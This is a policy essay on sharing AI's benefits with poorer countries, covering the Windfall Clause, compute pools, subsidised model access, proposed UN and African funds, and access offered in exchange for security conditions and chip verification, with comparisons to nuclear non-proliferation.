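In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy is worth $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent of the remaining $2.32 trillion. The total is about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

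The clause would raise far less from more ordinary profits. With the world economy at roughly its present size of $120 trillion, a company that made $200 billion in profit would owe only $800 million. Poor countries could therefore wait decades for the first large payment.

The idea was that companies might sign because the promise would cost them little in expectation. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1 percent chance of such profits and discounted future payments at about 10 percent a year. This gave an expected cost of $649 million, compared with the $414 million that the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash. (At exactly 10 percent I get closer to $1.1 billion, so their rate was probably a little higher.)

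The legal argument also depends on the clause having a low expected cost. American courts give managers wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what was known at the time. The paper compares the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. The options look excessive in hindsight but were reasonable when the company was worth about $100 million.

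By this reasoning, the promise gets harder to make as it becomes more likely to matter. A company with a 20 percent chance of such profits would face 20 times the expected cost, and its shareholders would have a much stronger reason to object. OpenAI initially capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to a non-profit. But Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, cite reports that it planned to drop this model to attract investors. They found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to share profits above a set level.

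O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing these profits might be better overall, but a windfall clause needs only a company's consent, and the money could more easily be spent abroad. The second point matters most to the Global Majority, because an American tax on an American company would mostly pay for American programmes.

*Democratising AI* (2023) adds that generative AI draws its value from centuries of human work, so sharing profits is partly compensation. This is a reasonable argument for sharing in general, but a poor way to decide who should get the money. A strict rule of payment for data would send most of the money to people who write in English and little to Yoruba speakers, who have contributed relatively little digital text.

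### Three motives and three routes

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for benefit sharing. The first is economic growth. Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and AI could raise productivity where they live. It could also take away work that poor countries now get because their wages are low. A country that exports call-centre services, for example, could lose income even if its citizens use AI every day.

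The second motive is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A frontier state may share AI to gain customers, allies or support for its export controls. It might also hope that other states will feel less need to race to build their own advanced systems, although in some models of AI competition, sharing technology could encourage a lagging state to join the race.

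These motives can favour different schemes. Free credits for an American cloud service could help a Ghanaian start-up grow and bring the supplier a new customer, but they would do little to make Ghana more independent. Cash would leave Ghana freer to choose how to spend the aid, though the US government would gain less influence from it.

There are also three main routes, each with its own practical problems:

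| | Resources for building AI | Access to finished models | Income from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could pay | Governments, philanthropists, development agencies or cloud companies | Developers through lower prices, or governments through subsidies | AI companies, taxpayers or a public investment fund |
| Who would decide | The owner of the chips, or a committee that allocates time on them | The developer or the funder | A company, a donor government or a fund's board |
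| What recipients need first | Power, internet access and trained staff | Internet access, devices and digital skills | A trustworthy way to deliver the money |
| What could go wrong | Chips sit idle, or the supplier withdraws them | The subsidy goes to people who would have paid anyway | Donors don't pay, or an intermediary misuses the money |

Sharing can also raise security risks, particularly when it spreads the means to build powerful systems.

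### Computing power, skills and data

Frontier states have little reason to give advanced chips away, so Dennis and colleagues consider two more realistic options. Several states could buy a shared pool of computing power, much as European countries pooled money for the physics laboratory CERN. Alternatively, a funder could subsidise developers who rent chips or buy their own.

Sharing a computing cluster makes most sense for countries that could not keep one busy alone. If a chip costs $30,000 and lasts four years, the purchase price works out at about $0.86 an hour when the chip runs all the time. When it runs a fifth of the time, the price rises to $4.28 per hour of use, before electricity, buildings and staff. At that level of use, renting the same chip for $3 an hour would be cheaper. Five neighbours that together kept the chip busy 80 percent of the time would bring the purchase price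 down to $1.07 per hour of use.

The pool's members would still have to agree on where to put the chips and who gets to use them first. The host could cut off its neighbours in a dispute, and all members would depend on exporting states for replacement chips. Dennis and colleagues want funders to set the access criteria together with the intended users. A fixed minimum share for each member would also help, because otherwise the country with the most engineers would probably use most of the pool.

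Most of the public schemes that Dennis and colleagues name are in rich countries, including national research resources in the United States and Britain and the European Union's EuroHPC supercomputing programme. India is an exception. Its IndiaAI programme subsidises computing power for domestic developers, and applications built on open-source models are central to its plans. A national scheme avoids disputes between countries over who gets computing power first, but it suits a country with India's budget and workforce far better than a small, poor one. It also leaves India dependent on imported chips.

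Computing power is of little use without people who have the skills to use it. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. At that rate, a programme has to train about five people for each one who stays, so it may be worth spending some of the money on research jobs. Companies already pay for some of this work. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced an innovation lab in Nairobi as part of a $1 billion digital initiative for Kenya, though it is unclear from that total how much will go to training.

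Evidence on training programmes can also be weak. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) praises a German course for foreign officials, where more than 87 percent of graduates reportedly "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". This figure doesn't show what the course added, because one official can't implement a national strategy alone, and governments that send people on such a course may well have been planning a strategy already.

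**Data and know-how.** Data is cheaper to share than chips because copying it costs almost nothing. Aya, a project run by the Canadian AI company Cohere, collected public training data in dozens of underrepresented languages. But the companies with the most computing power can also benefit most from free data. One remedy is a data trust, which would license the data to developers and collect a percentage of the resulting revenue. Publishing details of training methods likewise helps those with enough chips to use them, and leading companies have become more secretive as competition has grown.

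#### Could suppliers use sharing to coerce recipients?

Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A frontier state could restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could share its models generously until another country's public services depended on them, then threaten to withdraw them.

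I think the risk of coercion is a serious objection to some forms of sharing and a weak one to others. A supplier can cancel cloud credits overnight. Chips that a country owns keep working for some years before they need replacing. Nobody can take back a published dataset or an engineer's training. A government worried about coercion should therefore use credits for work that it could move or interrupt, and direct longer-term help toward skills and data. It could also ask for a long notice period and the right to move its work to another supplier.

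### Cheaper access to finished models

Most people don't need to build a model, so a lower price for using one would help them more directly. According to Dennis and colleagues, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere in January 2025. That is $240 a year, or at least 21 percent of average income per person in a low-income country.

A developer could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business do for some products. Dennis and colleagues knew of no leading AI developer that had made large reductions of this kind by early 2025. Customers in rich countries might use software to hide their location and get the lower price, although checks on payment cards could limit this. Running costs are probably a bigger obstacle. An extra viewer costs a streaming company very little, but each request to an AI model uses computing power, so a developer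 can't cut prices far without losing money.

Governments could pay the difference through export finance. The Export-Import Bank of the United States already finances foreign purchases of American technology, but it authorised less than $8 million for AI between January 2020 and September 2023, or about $2 million a year across all eligible countries. Such finance is politically easier than aid because it supports domestic companies, but for the same reason it limits the buyer's choice of supplier.

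#### Would access spread without help?

Benefit sharing may be redundant if market forces will spread AI's benefits anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that prices have been falling and that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded Meta's open-weight model Llama 2. Usage figures also suggest that basic AI tools are spreading quickly among people already online.

This is a good argument against subsidising chatbot subscriptions for everyone, since some of the subsidy in Lagos would go to programmers who already pay for one. But it is weak when applied to help with internet connections, local-language data or safety tests, which markets tend to undersupply where customers are poor.

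A funder could avoid some of this waste by paying only for what the market hasn't provided. In an advance market commitment, for example, the funder promises to buy a product if someone builds one that meets agreed requirements. A health ministry and its donors could promise to pay for a Hausa-language maternal health service that passes local tests, and they would keep their money if nobody built one. Because good advice is little help if the nearest clinic has no midwife, the requirements would have to cover health results as well as the software.

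In 2023, Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and African partners took a more conventional approach, committing £80 million (about $100 million) to AI programmes for African development. Dennis and colleagues would start with specialised tools of this kind and with digital infrastructure, because specialised tools are less likely to help an attacker than a general-purpose model is.

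### Income from AI

Cash is more flexible than chips or subscriptions because a government could spend it on computing power, or on power lines or teachers if those would help more. Using cash also requires the least AI capacity from the recipient.

The hard part is deciding who gets the money. The $488 billion in the Windfall Clause example would give each of the world's roughly eight billion people about $61 a year if shared equally, or almost $700 each if it went only to the 700 million people in extreme poverty. Paying people directly could bypass corrupt officials, but it would let a foreign company make large decisions about another country's welfare spending. Sending the money through governments would avoid that problem but make it harder to check where the money went.

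A public body could also buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. The shares would gain value as the industry grew, so they would offer some insurance against the disruption that powerful AI might cause. But someone would have to pay for the shares first, and the shares could lose much of their value. They might also pay no dividends for years, since some leading developers were reportedly making losses in early 2025.

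#### Will anyone pay?

Frontier states could also tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but their record on aid is not encouraging. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's longstanding target of 0.7 percent of national income, and no court can make the others pay. Companies also have a reason to refuse, since they need money to train their next models.

I find this objection convincing for large, unconditional transfers, but less so for smaller schemes that also serve the donor. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, is some evidence that such schemes can work. But rich countries could see the deaths that its money would prevent. The case for an AI fund is less immediate, and the fund would have to compete with health programmes for the same aid budgets.

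### The proposed UN fund

The Global Digital Compact asked the UN Secretary-General to propose voluntary ways to finance AI capacity, and António Guterres submitted his report in July 2025. He proposed a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, spent over two to four years. The fund would focus on countries at the lowest of five levels of AI capacity, where private loans are extremely hard to get. In 2024, 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

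The fund would pay for a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models, along with a national strategy. The report counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are landlocked, small islands or among the least developed. Split equally, the money would give each country between $11 million and $33 million in total. At $30,000 a chip, the lower figure would buy about 360 chips and leave nothing for electricity or staff. A share of this size could support a useful national centre that mostly rents computing power and adapts existing models, but not one that trains advanced models. The report suggests helping a first group of countries, which would make the grants larger but leave the other countries waiting.

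A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and other stakeholders, including representatives of recipients, would guide decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposals. The report doesn't say how many seats recipients would have, which would largely determine whether they had real power.

The report suggests several ways to raise money:

- **Donations.** Governments and philanthropists would provide most of the core funding.
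- **A voluntary charge on technology transactions.** Large platforms would donate 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value. Raising $1 billion would take $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $2 trillion at the higher one.
- **Bonds.** Investors would provide money at the start, and donors would repay them over time through legally binding pledges. Vaccine bonds that work this way, with pledges of 10 to 20 years, nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years. The report expects AI bonds to have a much longer horizon.
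- **Debt swaps.** A creditor would cancel part of a country's debt if the country invested an equivalent amount in AI.

The transaction charge is the least convincing of these proposals. The report compares it to an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but that is only about $130 million a year. Governments such as France's also made passengers pay the ticket charge, whereas a platform could leave a voluntary scheme whenever its profits fell.

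Bonds are better suited to work that has to start quickly, but they mostly bring future aid forward. Donors still have to pay, which leaves less aid for later years. Debt swaps may not free much money either. A government that would have paid a creditor $10 million has to spend the same amount on AI, even if it needs nurses more. It gains only if AI investment is worth more to it than the alternatives, or if it can keep some of the savings.

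The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* tracking page marks the first milestone on AI financing as "Completed", but that milestone only required submitting the report. The fund was still a proposal when the General Assembly's new session began in September 2026. That month, dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI* (2026) listed it among the things Guterres had called for.

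AI came up in 128 of 194 national and other statements in the session's opening debate, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Guterres said in his speech that developing countries must not miss out on AI's benefits, according to ITWeb's *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*. But on 23 November he was still describing the fund as something he had proposed, WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports. By then a UN-supported network for building AI capacity had 27 centres in five regions. The centres could help countries share expertise, but they cannot replace grants.

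This is a very bad time to start a new fund. In January 2026 Guterres warned that the UN itself faced "imminent financial collapse" because of record unpaid contributions. *Moving from Crisis Management to Resource Mobilization in the UN80 Process* (Franczak and Abrar, 2026) adds that foreign aid is contracting sharply. American support also looks unlikely. A White House adviser told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". A fund that pays for training and computers doesn't regulate anyone, so the US could support it without changing that position, but I don't expect it to. Since contributions are voluntary, a few willing donors could still start a smaller fund without waiting for the largest states.

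### Pledges and money in Africa

Several of the largest announcements are for Africa. They are hard to compare because some are for grants or loans from a particular institution, and others are for money the organisers hope to raise.

| Scheme | Amount announced | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| African AI fund, Kigali summit | $60 billion (April 2025) | Summit resolved to establish it |
| Emirati initiative for Africa | $1 billion (November 2025) | Slightly over 10 percent "being currently deployed" in November 2026 |
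| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $1 billion a year for ten years (February 2026) | Moving into delivery, with five countries first |
| Africa AI Frontier Technology Fund | $10 billion (November 2026) | Proposal by a former development bank president |

The Kigali fund is by far the largest announced. It would provide about $1.1 billion per country if divided equally among Africa's 54 countries. But three months later, the UN warned in its financing report that many such announcements were preliminary and that several had no clear source of funding. Even if the fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable states elsewhere might still have no comparable support.

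The newest proposal comes from Akinwumi Adesina, former head of the African Development Bank, who wants a $10 billion fund to anchor a wider $50 billion effort (Whitehead, 2026, *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund to Put Africa at the Front*). Another proposal of this size, 19 months after Kigali, suggests he doesn't expect existing schemes to meet the need.

The United Arab Emirates has gone further than most towards actual spending. It launched its AI initiative for Africa at the G20 summit in Johannesburg, and a year later an official gave a figure that implies just over $100 million was "being currently deployed". Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI fund for Africa receives over $1 billion in project inquiries* (2026) reports inquiries worth more than the whole fund. These inquiries are weak evidence of what African governments want, because the official was describing interest from Emirati exporters.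 The export-finance office that handles the money can lend to governments that buy Emirati products. Such loans may pay for useful hospital software or data centres, but they don't create a shared pool of computing power, and African companies may struggle to compete for the work.

The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme run the AI 10 Billion Initiative. They plan to identify where AI could raise productivity in each country, prepare projects for financing and bring investors together, according to *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Initiative From Launch to Delivery*. They aim to reach 20 countries by the end of 2027. The partners also aim to mobilise $1 billion a year, according to Whitehead (2026) in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*, so the figure is a target rather than spending or a firm commitment.

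The backers also say the initiative could contribute to 25 million new jobs by 2035. Ten billion dollars comes to $400 per job, which is far too little to create most jobs directly. The claim makes sense only if other investment and wider growth create most of the jobs, and it would then be difficult to say how many came from the initiative itself.

The partners argue that enough capital already exists but that investors lack a shared focus. This may be true in Kenya or Morocco, where a well-prepared project could attract a commercial loan. It is much less likely to be true in the poorest countries. The UN report finds that returns there are often too low for private investors, so those countries mostly need grants.

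In AI infrastructure, long-term loans suit power lines and fibre-optic cables better than advanced chips. Lines and cables can earn money for decades, so a government can reasonably repay their cost over 15 years. If it bought chips with a 15-year loan, it could still be paying for the first set after replacing them twice.

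## 2024 to 2025: access offered in exchange for security conditions

From 2024, several researchers proposed giving countries chips, models or income if they accepted limits on what they did with them and let outsiders check. Most funds for AI capacity require little of recipients beyond spending the money well. Dennis and colleagues describe the proposed exchange as making access to benefits conditional on compliance with safety protocols. The short-lived AI Diffusion Rule included a small version of it, a higher chip cap for governments that gave security assurances.

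### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, took his model from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which offered the world peaceful uses of nuclear technology under international supervision. O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI and led the paper on the windfall clause, wants the United States and its democratic allies to form the core of a group whose members make three commitments:

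- **Regulation.** Each member holds the most advanced models developed or used on its territory to common standards, which cover only catastrophic risks.
- **Benefit sharing.** The members that gain most from AI pay for programmes that spread the benefits, especially to members in the Global South.
- **Non-proliferation.** Members keep high-risk models, and the chips and cloud computing needed to build them, away from states outside the group.

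The benefits compensate members for the cost of regulation, and the export controls stop outsiders from undercutting them. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to advanced chips and models. This threat is strong because the United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. O'Keefe accepts that it would be much weaker if China built an independent chip industry and did not join.

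Recipients would choose from benefits including subsidised use of models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing power, training and cash. O'Keefe wants the likely recipients to be "in the driver's seat" when members define these benefits. He also warns that a state could join, collect chips and model weights, then leave the agreement and keep them. Subsidised use of a hosted model avoids this risk because the supplier can end access when the state leaves.

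*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds institutions to a similar plan. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that met the agency's standards. The agreement would need the active support of only five chip-producing economies: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. None is in the Global Majority, so the people most affected by the conditions would have no control over the supply.

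Belfield expects critics to call this an unfair division of the world, and says importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent it. He replies that the United States already restricts chips and will keep doing so, whereas his agreement would at least show a refused country what it must do to qualify. This is a fair point for countries that now need a licence and have no clear way to become exempt. The agreement offers much less to Kenya or Nigeria, which can mostly buy chips without a licence under the rules of late 2026 and could face more conditions than they do now.

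The online essay *Sharing the AI Windfall* considers the trade from the US side and distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power. A benefit, such as monitored use of a model, leaves the balance of power between supplier and recipient roughly unchanged. Sharing power changes that balance, for example by giving the recipient unmonitored use of the strongest models or a say in how the supplier develops them. Many offers to the Global Majority are limited in this respect. A seat on an advisory group, for example, is a benefit that does not include the power to decide the rules. The essay suggests sharing power mainly where the United States wants a large sacrifice in return, and a country with no advanced AI programme to give up has little to offer of that kind.

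### The Oxford proposals

The Oxford white paper of October 2024 starts from the position of countries that lack access. Adan and colleagues propose three remedies: interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance. Each can be read as a response to a different problem. A frontier state that gains nothing from sharing will not share for long. A recipient that had no part in writing the conditions may treat them as foreign control and drop them when it can. A supplier that can't tell what happens to its technology will tend to assume the worst. O'Keefe's plan is strong on interest alignment and safety assurance but weaker on participation, since recipients would help define the benefits while the United States and its allies controlled the hardware.

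A year later, a larger Oxford group developed the idea in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), which defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". The framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. Recipients would mostly receive the first two, while the third would mostly be an obligation on them.

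The framework also sets out what Global Majority states need before they are ready for such a trade. This could be circular, because a government needs engineers and a competent regulator to show that it can handle advanced AI securely, and capacity-building is meant to help provide both. Basic training and connectivity therefore have to come first and without security conditions, which is reasonable because they pose little danger.

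A workshop behind the framework produced some practical proposals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) recommends shared public AI resources, a review led by Global Majority countries of AI's harms and benefits after deployment, and coalitions based on shared needs instead of a North–South divide. It also recommends patent pools, in which owners license their inventions together, as they have done for some medicines. Pools would help less with AI, because a drug patent has to disclose how to make the drug, while AI developers protect their best models mainly by keeping the weights and training methods secret.

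A later proposal, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), calls for "controlled" flows of computing power, algorithms and data to developing countries. Its precedent is the technology-transfer provisions of the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. That precedent is discouraging because the agreement only requires rich countries to offer their companies incentives to transfer technology to the least developed countries, and companies can ignore those incentives.

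### When would each side accept?

A simple example shows what the trade depends on. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose a frontier state gains 10 in sales and goodwill by sharing a technology but loses 100 if someone misuses it. If the chance of misuse is 20 percent, the expected loss is 20, so sharing is worth 10 − 20 = −10 and the state refuses. If security conditions cut the chance to 5 percent, sharing is worth 10 − 5 = 5 and the state agrees. With these numbers, the state will share whenever the chance of misuse is below 10 percent.

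The recipient values access at 30, and meeting the conditions costs it 8, so the offer is worth 22. Whether it accepts depends on what else it can get:

| Rival's unconditional offer is worth | Conditional offer is worth | Recipient's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 22 | Accepts the conditions |
| 25 | 22 | Takes the rival's offer |

In the second case, the frontier state could still outbid the rival. It would gain 5 from a deal, so it could spend 4 on the recipient's behalf, for instance by paying for audits and guards. The recipient would then get 26, compared with 25 from the rival, and the frontier state would keep 1. Cheaper conditions would also help. This interest alignment gives suppliers a reason to drop any condition whose cost to the recipient outweighs the reduction in danger.

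Real negotiators don't know these numbers and have reasons to distort them. A supplier can exaggerate the risk to justify conditions meant to protect its market share, and a recipient can exaggerate the rival's offer. Independent tests of what a model can do would help reveal when a supplier is exaggerating the risk, though the supplier usually controls who may run them.

The example also leaves out a reason that a worried supplier might share anyway: the rival may supply the recipient without conditions if the frontier state refuses. If this creates a 15 percent chance of the same loss, refusing is worth −15 instead of zero, and sharing without conditions, at −10, looks like the better choice.

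### Competition between suppliers

If two suppliers believe a customer will get the technology anyway, both may drop conditions they would prefer to keep. To extend the invented example, suppose suppliers A and B each gain 10 from their customers. Each supplier's technology has a 5 percent chance of misuse with conditions and a 20 percent chance without them, and misuse causes damage of 100, split equally between the suppliers. If only one supplier drops its conditions, it takes customers worth 9 from the other.

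| | B keeps conditions | B drops conditions |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps conditions** | A: 5, B: 5 | A: −11.5, B: 6.5 |
| **A drops conditions** | A: 6.5, B: −11.5 | A: −10, B: −10 |

If A drops its conditions while B keeps them, for example, A earns 19 and expects to lose 12.5 from misuse (10 from its own technology and 2.5 from B's), which leaves 6.5. A does 1.5 better by dropping its conditions whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But if both drop their conditions, each ends up with −10 instead of the 5 it would have had if both had kept them.

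The recipient in the example gets 30 without conditions and only 22 with them, so it gains from this competition as long as the misuse harms someone else. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls middle powers that can deal with both the United States and China "technological swing states". Brazil or Indonesia may use that position to get better terms. Small countries have less to bargain with and still suffer if a customer elsewhere misuses the technology.

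American policy advice already assumes such competition. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended that Washington use chips as leverage in deals with geopolitical swing states, and warned that excessive control would shut American companies out of major foreign markets. O'Keefe likewise expects his group to compete with "more laissez-faire" Chinese offers. China had few advanced chips to spare for export in 2025, so its offer was probably weak for a country that wanted a large data centre but much stronger for one that needed only a good model.

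#### What could keep the conditions in place

If all suppliers demand the same checks, none can win customers by demanding fewer. Bioni and colleagues suggest common procurement guidelines for the G7, set at a level that developing economies can also meet. The level matters for security conditions too, because a standard that only rich countries can meet would exclude poor countries regardless of their conduct.

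Suppliers that expect to compete for decades have more to lose by dropping their security conditions. In the example, a supplier that drops them gains 1.5 once, but if its rival then does the same, it loses 15 in every later round. It should keep the conditions even if it cares only a tenth as much about the next round as about this one.

This result depends on both suppliers believing in the danger. If they thought the chance of misuse without conditions was only 6 percent, they would have to value the next round about 90 percent as much as this one to keep common conditions in place. Disagreement over the size of the risk may therefore undermine those conditions more than willingness to cheat does.

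Suppliers also need to be able to tell when a rival drops its security conditions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment, in which the United States and the Soviet Union, though enemies, worked together on methods for checking nuclear tests and made later arms control easier. More suppliers would make agreement harder. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raises this as a possible drawback of spreading computing power to many states, although it also supports wider access as a way to reduce inequality.

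Nuclear suppliers faced the same temptation. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil reactors, along with uranium enrichment and plutonium separation technology that the United States would not sell. That year the main suppliers, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and they later published common export guidelines. Rival suppliers can evidently agree on conditions, but it took India's 1974 nuclear test to bring these suppliers together, and their customers took no part in the talks.

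### Checking that recipients keep the conditions

A supplier can check on a recipient in several ways, which differ in what they reveal and in how much control the recipient loses.

| Means | What it can verify | What it can miss | What the recipient gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access with customer checks | Who has an account and what they ask the model to do | Front companies; harmful work split into innocent-looking requests | Privacy from the supplier, which can also end the service |
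| Secure regional data centre | Who enters, who rents the chips, whether files leave | Misuse by an approved customer | Some control over staff, customers and growth |
| Chip-location check | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip is doing, and for whom | Little, unless the supplier can also disable the chip |
| Inspection | Whether the chips are present and intact | Past use, if the operator kept no reliable records | Entry for foreign inspectors and some commercial secrecy |

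#### Hosted access

With hosted access, a supplier can enforce many conditions without visiting the country. Argüello (2025), in *Toward a Dual-Risk Framework for AI Governance*, notes that a developer can update, monitor or shut off a hosted model. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists other adjustments. A supplier could offer a narrow medical model instead of a general one, or a model one to three generations behind its best. It could also limit how fast the model runs or how many copies run at once.

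These controls let a supplier widen access gradually, which is better for both sides than all-or-nothing access. But they give the supplier nearly all the power. A tax authority that uses a hosted model may have to let a foreign company see its citizens' records, and it has no physical asset left if the company leaves. The enforceable guarantees of access that Bioni and colleagues want would help, and the American restrictions of 2026 showed why they matter. A contract could, for example, allow an immediate cut-off only for documented misuse and require a year's notice for anything else.

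#### Secure data centres

A regional data centre can serve several countries and keeps sensitive records closer to where they originate. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, recommended that the United States keep working with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia on secure data centres. It wanted the security measures to also prevent either country from overtaking the United States in computing power. That second aim has little to do with theft or misuse, so a host could follow every security rule and its supplier could still refuse to let the site expand.

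The required level of security can also be unrealistic. Belfield describes a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024, no AI company met even the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. A supplier that demanded the fourth or fifth level from a data centre in Nairobi would have been asking for more security than American developers had achieved.

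#### Location checks

The most developed method of checking a chip's location measures how quickly it replies. A trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the response. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than about 500 kilometres away. The chip might be in Singapore, but it can't be in China. (Belfield puts the extra delay for a chip moved from Europe to China at a few microseconds. It would be tens of milliseconds, which makes the method easier.)

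A slow reply proves much less than a fast one, because a poor connection also causes delay. A chip at a provincial university in Zambia could be in the right place and still fail the test. Suppliers would need trusted servers in many more African cities to apply the check fairly. The method also can't detect a customer abroad who rents a correctly located chip over the internet, as Chinese companies have done.

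Some chip designs would impose stricter controls. A chip with limited networking could run models but would be hard to connect into the large clusters that train them. Belfield suggests that suppliers could sell such chips to countries that can't get ordinary ones, which would suit a hospital system well. Another design would require each chip to receive regular digital permission to keep working. This would discourage smuggling, but it would also let a foreign government turn off a country's data centres. Of the methods discussed here, this one takes the most sovereignty from the recipient, and few governments would accept it for essential services if they had a choice.

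#### Inspection

Inspectors can confirm that chips are present and that nobody has tampered with them. Belfield would start with a registry of the most advanced chips, which would need reports from only six companies at first, and then check it with random audits. If 5 percent of the chips in a large data centre are missing, an inspector who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If only 0.5 percent are missing, the chance falls to 26 percent, so audits would detect large-scale diversion far more reliably than the gradual loss of a few chips.

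Powerful countries have also resisted inspection. Soviet objections delayed arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets. Belfield would therefore inspect only the largest clusters and look mainly for tampering with remote monitoring. Such monitoring can show that a chip is busy without revealing what it is computing. Most inspections would take place in frontier states, which have most of the large clusters, and this would make the agreement much easier to defend than one that sent inspectors only to recipients.

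#### Who checks the supplier?

Recipients also take a risk, since a supplier may secure their commitments and then withdraw access. *Sharing the AI Windfall* lists ways to make American promises more believable: a record of keeping earlier promises, small reversible steps, treaties, outside verification, and valuable assets held in escrow. A third party would hold these assets and hand them over if the supplier broke its word. A recipient could also give up a sensitive project in stages, only as computing power arrived.

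Escrow is probably the most useful of these to a small country, because it doesn't depend on goodwill or on a court that can compel the United States. Between January 2025 and November 2026, Washington announced a chip cap for most of the world, withdrew it and imposed licence requirements on five more countries, so a government that had planned around any one of these policies would soon have had to start again.

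### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of this exchange often point to nuclear energy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries do not use its help for military purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made this bargain explicit. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, under which inspectors account for their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament.

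The bargain has lasted, and Belfield counts 178 of the UN's 193 member states as members of the IAEA. But O'Keefe acknowledges that some in the Global South think the promised benefits fell short. The nuclear powers also still have their weapons. States can also defect. North Korea joined the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

#### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

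India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The reactor used heavy water from the United States. Political scientists disagree about how typical this case was.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, particularly if they also faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) found a similar pattern for IAEA assistance with producing and processing nuclear fuel.

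In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Matthew Kroenig blamed a much narrower kind of help, such as weapon designs, bomb-grade material and plants that can make it. Nicholas Miller went further in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argues that such a programme makes the technical work easier, but also makes a secret weapons effort easier to detect and gives the country more to lose from sanctions.

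These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies count different things. An agreement to train physicists differs from a working power station that depends on imported fuel. Cause is also hard to establish, because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign civilian agreements. The type of help seems to matter more than the amount. For AI, this favours generous access to finished services and specialised tools, with strict conditions only for the weights of dangerous models and for clusters large enough to train them.

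Miller's explanation should also make recipients cautious. If civilian programmes restrain governments by making them depend on foreign suppliers, then the dependence that suppliers call a safeguard also exposes recipients to coercion.

#### Where AI differs

AI is in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. Belfield reports that each of the sensitive goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Advanced chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state that breaks an agreement can keep its chips but soon falls behind.

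Model weights are harder to control than uranium because they can be copied. An inspector can weigh uranium and see that some is missing, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. Expelling a state that already has the weights would not recover them, so later inspections can't replace a careful decision about whether to share them.

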